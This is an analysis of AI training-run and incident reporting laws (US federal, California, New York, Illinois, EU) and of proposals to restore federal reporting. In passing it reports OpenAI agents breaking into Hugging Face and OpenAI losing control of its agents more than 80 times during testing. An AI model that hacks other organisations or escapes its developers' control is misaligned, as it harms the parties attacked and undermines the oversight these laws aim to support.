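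A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The second condition makes early notice possible. EU lawmakers explained in recital 112 of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, that developers plan large training runs and allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will qualify.

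A developer could therefore have to notify the Commission before training starts. It is less clear how certain its plans must be before the duty applies. A company might argue that it did not "know" until it had reserved the machines, or until an early part of the run had gone well.

The notification must include evidence that the model meets the threshold. The provider can also argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. If the provider does not notify the Commission, but the Commission learns of the model anyway, it can designate the model as one with systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

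The European Commission explains that these rules apply to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. An American developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to notify the EU about a training run in Texas. A developer that intends to keep a model for its own use could argue that it has nothing to report, so the EU may not learn about the secret internal models that BIS's rule would have covered.

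These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and the Commission can demand this documentation. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

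### Comparison with the revoked federal duty

The three states are similar enough to share a column.

| | Biden's order and BIS's proposed rule | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before or during training | Yes, including planned runs | None | Yes, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations |
| Security of weights | Who owns and holds them, and how they are protected | A published description of how the developer protects unreleased weights | A duty to protect the model, with details on request |
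| Test results | Results of relevant red-team tests | Published summaries at release, and private summaries of internal-use risks | A duty to test, with results on request |
| Clusters | Yes | None | None |
| Confidentiality | Survey answers protected by section 705(d) | Much of the information is public; California keeps filed reports confidential | Officials must protect confidential information |

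The states require more than Biden's order did in one respect. A large developer in California must publish a framework describing its security measures, and can be fined if it doesn't follow it. But the framework can be quite general. Officials would learn little from a sentence saying that the company restricts access to its model weights and monitors for intruders, because it wouldn't show how well the company does either.

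SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports of wrongdoing are exempt from California's public records law.

None of the four governments asks developers who owns or possesses their model weights. None asks about large computing clusters as such either, so a cloud company that builds an enormous data centre but trains no models has nothing to report to any of them.

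### Who would hear about one training run?

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company, plans its first large run in 2028, when all of these laws should be in force. Its other products brought in $600 million in 2027, so it will count as a large frontier developer. The run needs 2 × 10^26 operations. On a cluster that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second, this takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

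Larkspur approves the plan on 10 January 2028 and trains the model from 1 March to 27 April. Staff start using it on 1 May, after the company has assessed the risks of internal use. Larkspur releases the model in the United States and Europe on 15 September, and nothing goes wrong at any stage.

| Date in 2028 | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | BIS, if its rule had taken effect | Larkspur is planning a run above 10^26 operations |
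| By 24 January | The European Commission | The model will pass 10^25 operations |
| About 1 August | State offices in California, New York and Illinois | A summary of the risks of using the model internally |
| 15 September | Everyone, including federal officials | The transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments |
| After the first annual audit | Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | Whether Larkspur complied with Illinois's law |

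Larkspur must also publish its framework on its website, but readers cannot tell from it when a run will start. The running total would pass 10^25 operations on 3 March, less than three days into training. Even if Larkspur insisted that it could not be certain of reaching that total until then, it would have to notify the Commission by 17 March.

So the European Commission would know about the model nearly eight months before anyone in Washington had to. Under BIS's rule, if BIS had sent questions about the finished model a week after the July filing, Larkspur would also have had to answer them by about 21 August. This time, the test results would have arrived before release.

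With revenue of $400 million, Larkspur would still be a frontier developer but not a large one. The states would not require a framework, internal-use summaries or an audit from it, and its transparency report could leave out the tests. The EU's deadline would not change, because its threshold depends on computing power, not revenue. State officials might therefore learn nothing about a young company's dangerous model until the day of its release.

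### What the states have learned so far

Little of what developers have filed is public. Cal OES is due to start producing annual reports on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, but it must combine the information and remove companies' names. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have announced a fine under these disclosure rules.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. That fits the law's definition, since nobody appears to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have applied either if officials there interpreted the same template the same way.

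OpenAI itself then asked for a broader law. In a post described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for attempts to get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but monitoring helps officials only if developers must also report what they find.

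California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, obtained some information through an investigation instead. He opened it in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

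California alleges that the subpoena produced little else. Its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), describes OpenAI's response as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

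Bonta brought the case under general law. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) names the state's Unfair Competition Law, and NPR also reports a public nuisance claim. So the best-known number about OpenAI's incidents came from an investigation after the harm, not from a routine filing under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

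### What can reach Washington

Federal officials can most easily get this information online. The frameworks and transparency reports are public, as is the figure of 80 incidents in the California complaint. All of this becomes available only when a model is released or later, and developers decide much of the detail.

SB 53 also lets the Attorney General or Cal OES send the federal government confidential reports about critical safety incidents or from employees who raise concerns, after considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Sharing is optional, so Cal OES could keep every report to itself without breaking the law. The clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risks, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Those summaries are the filings most likely to describe an unreleased model, and they are also the hardest to share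 with federal agencies.

A developer might also have to contact a federal agency directly. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which would presumably include the FBI.

Employees are another possible source. A frontier developer in California may not stop staff who handle critical safety risks from telling a federal authority about a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. An employee who knew the company had misdescribed its tests could go to Washington without waiting for Cal OES to act. Federal officials cannot count on such reports, which depend on an employee deciding to speak.

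California has also prepared in case Washington starts collecting incident reports itself. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard did not require a report to California. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

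BIS's old proposal would probably not have qualified, because it did not require incident reports. The White House's October statement that companies have a duty to report security incidents comes closer, but Cal OES would need an actual standard to compare with its own and does not appear to have designated one.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company testing a model for the armed forces might therefore have to withhold from California information that the armed forces already have.

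The federal government has less claim to the information the EU collects. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with an American agency for these notifications appears to be public. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Federal officials could learn from that list that a model had been classified, but not necessarily how large the training run was or when the developer notified the Commission.

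Commerce could ask developers for copies of their EU notifications, or demand them under the Defense Production Act while the Act remains in force. A company would have little basis to object that Commerce should get notice of planned runs from another regulator, because no state collects such notices and Commerce has no obvious right to see the EU's files.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit state AI laws. Three of its instructions could affect these disclosures. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for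 AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override one, as can an agency using power Congress gave it, and SB 53 expressly yields to federal law in that case. But Congress rejected one proposal to ban state AI regulation. In late 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed another, in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a disclosure standard, and its authority to do so is doubtful, because it regulates communications and an AI model is not obviously a communications service.

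States kept enacting AI laws after Trump's order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of it, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and Illinois enacted its law seven months later. No court appears to have blocked the disclosure rules in any of the three states.

A First Amendment challenge would be somewhat stronger here than against BIS's proposal, because developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports, which makes them more like the social media companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A state could more easily defend the requirement to file confidential reports. If the Justice Department won only against the publication requirements, federal officials would lose the disclosures they can now read without asking.

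## Was compulsory reporting worth having, and should it return?

Quarterly reports would probably have been worth collecting, because they would have cost companies little and given officials information about training runs and security that they can't reliably get elsewhere. Keeping the reports secret and finding people who could use them would have been harder. By late 2026, OpenAI and the sponsors of two bills in Congress wanted some form of compulsory reporting, but they were mostly interested in accidents and automated research, not in advance notice of training runs.

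### What supporters hoped to gain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned about AI that surpasses human abilities, told BIS in October 2024 that it supported the rule mainly because it would give officials time to prepare. If officials hear in April that a company will train a much larger model in August, they can arrange for weapons specialists to test it and press hospitals and power companies to fix old software. Officials who first hear of the model at its release have to do this while attackers are already trying it out. They can't learn what a model will be able to do from a notice of its training run, so MIRI (2024) also wanted BIS to ask for companies' internal forecasts.

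MIRI suggested that questions about security cover recent break-ins and near misses, staff vetting, and former employees who had worked with secrets. An official who found a serious weakness could have warned the company, or a defence contractor about to rely on its model, but could not have ordered the company to fix it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but conceded that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly".

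The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the rule, agreed in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the reported information would help the government understand the industry's abilities and weak points.

Companies used to publish more of this information voluntarily. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI described the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020. A developer that did this alone today would help its rivals and get nothing in return. A confidential reporting duty would require every large developer to report, without showing the reports to its rivals. This is probably the best argument for making reports compulsory.

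### Would it have cost too much?

Three trade associations told BIS that its estimate of about 333 hours a year per company was too low, though none gave its own estimate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) said its members' experience also suggested it was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the work would take longer because each report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computers, build the models, carry out red-team tests and forecast customers' demand.

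If BIS underestimated the reporting time by a factor of ten, each company would spend about 3,330 hours a year on reports, which is less than two people's full-time work. At $300 an hour, that is $1 million per company, or $15 million for 15 companies. The smallest reportable training run, at 10^26 operations, would take about 69 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, so a year of reporting would add less than 1%. The Center for AI Policy likewise considered the reporting cost minimal compared with the cost of building large models.

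The hours spent on reporting matter a little more than this suggests, because some would come from the people who test models for danger. But the rule would not have caused much delay, since no company had to wait for BIS before training or releasing a model.

The three associations wanted fewer reports, but none asked BIS to withdraw the rule. The Chamber proposed annual reports. CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024) would have accepted annual or six-monthly ones, and CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions.

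Fewer reports would have given officials less warning of a model like the one that Larkspur, an imaginary company, started training on 1 August and released on 10 November. If companies had filed once a year on 15 January, BIS would have first heard of the model more than two months after its release. If they had also filed on 15 July, BIS would have heard of it 17 days before training began.

BIS could have saved companies work without giving up this warning. CCIA wanted companies that had already reported a model or cluster to be able to confirm that nothing had changed, and the Chamber asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter. BIS had promised in its Federal Register introduction that a company with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect". It only needed to state this clearly in the rule's text.

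SIIA also worried about start-ups, and the Center for Data Innovation worried about open-source projects, which may have no clear owner and whose contributors may work informally and across borders. But few informal groups can pay for more than $100 million of computing. A large company or a group of universities might train an open model of that size, but when asked who possesses the published weights, it could easily answer that anyone who has downloaded them does.

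### A store of secrets

Storing the reports safely was a more serious problem than paying for them. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information and objected to BIS's plan to use email. Encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second message gives little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. SIIA suggested an online portal like the one CISA uses for software security statements, with the reports kept on an isolated system. The Center for AI Policy proposed encrypted file sharing.

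MIRI wanted three levels of secrecy. Secret training methods, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details would get the strictest protection. Officials could share test results with selected agencies and release general information more widely. MIRI also argued that the data's sensitivity did not justify accepting weak reporting.

These measures would reduce the risk, but supporters were also asking BIS to collect more dangerous material and share it with more people. According to *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, wanted the raw questions and answers from red-team tests. It had a good reason, because a model that gives 99 useless answers about biological weapons and one workable method can still have a reassuring average score. But the raw file would include that method, so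 BIS would hold the worst answers from every leading model.

In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that BIS sort the reports and pass the relevant ones to other bodies. This would make the reports more useful, but every extra copy could be stolen. BIS could reduce the risk by collecting the range of scores, which Chaudhry accepts as a minimum, and sending a specialist with a security clearance to read the raw answers at the company. Section 705 already lets the government inspect records on a company's premises.

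### A poor threshold and a step towards licensing

The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to replace the computing threshold with a performance threshold that would rise as AI improved. It noted that the US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had issued draft guidelines in July 2024 that recommended judging risk by capability.

MIRI and the Center for AI Policy agreed that computing power was an imperfect measure but supported using it until someone found a better one. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, by December 2026 a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using about 4 × 10^24, a twenty-fifth as many. BIS would have needed to review the threshold regularly, and MIRI pointed out that the reports would help it do so. A performance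 threshold could replace the computing threshold for finished models but not for planned runs, because nobody can test a model before training it.

Opponents also feared that reporting would lead to licensing. Some supporters did want more than information. MIRI hoped that reports could help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and suggested asking how operators would shut down a cluster in an emergency. If officials knew about a training run in advance and had a way to stop it, their power would be fairly close to that of requiring a licence.

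BIS's proposal gave officials no such power, and Congress could expressly withhold it in a reporting law. Officials could still misuse other laws. But Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any reporting rule, so opponents cannot rely on the absence of reports to prevent government control. Informal pressure remains a risk, especially if officials can ask open-ended questions about safety.

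### Who would have read the reports?

CCIA warned that quarterly reporting would force BIS to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA thought the volume could reduce the value of the data. With only about five new models a quarter, BIS could probably have managed the volume, but understanding the answers would have been harder.

SIIA's comment suggests that BIS's 2024 survey asked companies about their scores on standard performance tests, the role of outside evaluators, and their policies on pausing development. SIIA said that the tests were imperfect and that companies could game them. It also said that outside evaluators could give useful advice but usually weren't in a position to decide whether a model was fit for release. An official unaware of these limits could easily have read too much into a high score or an evaluator's approval.

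The Center for AI Policy therefore asked for enough resources and suggested regular meetings with the Pentagon's digital and AI office, whose staff know what the armed forces need. IAPS wanted companies, outside evaluators and others to help develop common reporting standards. The problem remained in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), another think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal regulation and found that comparable transparency reports and outside audits depended on earlier steps that OpenAI had not specified.

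This is a good reason to hire experts and agree on questions before demanding a lot of technical data. It is a weaker reason not to collect basic facts, because an official needs little expertise to understand that a company plans a training run in August.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

OpenAI had already proposed compulsory evaluations in its June plan. According to a summary quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend precautions but could not block a release. On 9 September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI went further and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted calls for regulation.

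OpenAI's policy chief set out the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The request included federal reports of serious incidents, though OpenAI was still working out which incidents should count. It also included common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their own successors. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems.

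Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists another request, for prompt written notice when a model gets past security controls. In Lehane's text, this notice would go to "affected parties". Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to write to Hugging Face after the July attack, but not necessarily to Commerce.

Lehane did not ask for advance notice of training runs or reports on computing clusters. Even if Congress gave OpenAI everything on its list, officials might still learn of a large training run only after it had finished.

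### The other proposals for new reporting

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed confidential quarterly reports to the federal government on how far developers had automated their own research. Developers would have to provide numbers that an auditor could check, describe how people supervised the work, and report any important change within four business days. The nonprofit's October proposal, which DiMolfetta reported while Clayton's task force was at work, appears to develop this idea. MIRI had suggested something similar in 2024, when it asked BIS to find out how companies were using AI to speed up their research.

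Two bills in Congress would also require reports, as Fist and colleagues describe:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act**, introduced in June 2026, would cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer would have to report, for example, a model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate advanced AI research.

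The first bill is much like California's law, except that the reports would go to the federal government. Fist and colleagues don't mention any requirement in either bill to announce a training run beforehand.

Lehane urged Congress to act before its adjournment, which was expected in December according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Neither bill appears to have passed by early December. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

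### Who still opposes compulsion?

NDTV reported that critics close to the White House argue leading AI companies want rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Stanciuc was also sceptical, saying that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. The concern is reasonable for compulsory testing and outside assessments, which could be expensive. It is less convincing for a short report from companies that have already spent over $100 million on a training run, provided Congress doesn't later extend the requirement to much smaller firms.

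Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, doubts that policymakers could design good rules. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), he complained that the public had to rely on "faith in the frontier labs". He still opposed imposing safety and security standards at that point. His doubts apply less to reporting, because officials can ask how a company protects its weights without knowing the best way to protect them. In June, he called OpenAI's plan for compulsory evaluations reasonable, according to Mowshowitz. He thought a civilian agency that ran mostly unclassified tests was less likely to become a licensing authority than the classified process in Trump's order.

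Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position in between. They support laws that require companies to disclose incidents and how they manage risk. But they advise against legally requiring companies to disclose the science behind AI progress or how far they have automated their research, and would rather persuade them to publish this. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to report on automation, but only to the government. The two groups therefore disagree about whether to compel companies to report the information they have the most commercial reason to withhold.

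### Which design would close which gap?

Congress or Commerce would first have to decide what triggers a report, when it is due and who has to send it. The main options would give officials quite different information.

| Design | Gap in federal knowledge it would close | What officials could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on computing power | Large training runs, including secret ones | Capable models trained cheaply |
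| Trigger based on research spending | Big research programmes with no single large run | A small company with an efficient method |
| Trigger based on capability | Dangerous models of any size | Models that nobody has tested yet |
| Trigger based on AI's role in research | How quickly developers are automating their work | Large runs planned mainly by people |
| Notice before training | Planned runs | What the model turns out to be able to do |
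| Report before release | Test results for new public models | Models used only internally |
| Reports from cloud providers | Rented clusters and unknown developers | Runs on a developer's own machines |

A reporting requirement triggered by research spending would cover a company that does many smaller training runs instead of one enormous one. At the assumed chip price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a developer could do 50 for roughly $700 million without any single run reaching Biden's threshold. A spending trigger would also cover a young company that has a lot of investors' money but too little revenue to count as a large developer in California. However, officials would have to define research spending carefully and adjust the spending threshold as computing became cheaper.

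AI's role in research would be difficult to use as a trigger for reporting. AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some include any use of AI to improve a model, while others mean a process with no human involvement. For years, developers have used older models to help write code for new ones, so the broad definition would probably already cover every leading developer. OpenAI says the fully autonomous kind is not happening today, so the narrow definition might cover nobody.

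The percentage of research led by AI would not be a reliable way to decide which companies must report, because each company could define "led" differently. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of its research and development, by which it meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. A rival whose AI did the same work could report 10% under a stricter definition. It would be easier to choose the companies by computing power or spending and then ask them all the same questions about automation.

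If a company decided on a large run between quarterly filings, MIRI wanted it to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. IAPS also wanted reports outside the quarterly schedule. In 2026, a week could be too long, because a site the size of Meta's Prometheus could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under four days. A company would need to notify officials before starting. Chaudhry's proposal that companies report an unforeseen dangerous ability within a week of discovering it would cover what they could not report in advance.

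Officials also need test results before anyone outside the company can use the model, which BIS's rule did not ensure. A new law could require a developer to file the results before release, but let it release the model as soon as it had filed. The developer would still not need permission. For models that stay inside the company, the same report could be due before staff begin using them widely.

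Cloud providers could help officials check what developers tell them. Chaudhry proposed that data centres report their chips and that chip makers report large sales, with checks on who the buyers are. If a provider reported a customer renting 100,000 chips and no developer had reported a training run, BIS would know whom to ask, though the customer might be using the chips for something else. A developer with its own data centre would not appear in a cloud provider's reports, so BIS would also need reports from owners of large clusters.

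If reporting returns, it would still make sense within Commerce for BIS to collect the reports and share dangerous-capability results with CAISI, as MIRI proposed for CAISI's predecessor. BIS has experience with compulsory surveys and confidential business data, and CAISI has experience testing models. Intelligence agencies might judge foreign threats better, but developers and the public would find it harder to see how they used the reports. IAPS and Chaudhry also wanted employees to be able to tell officials directly if their company had left something out.
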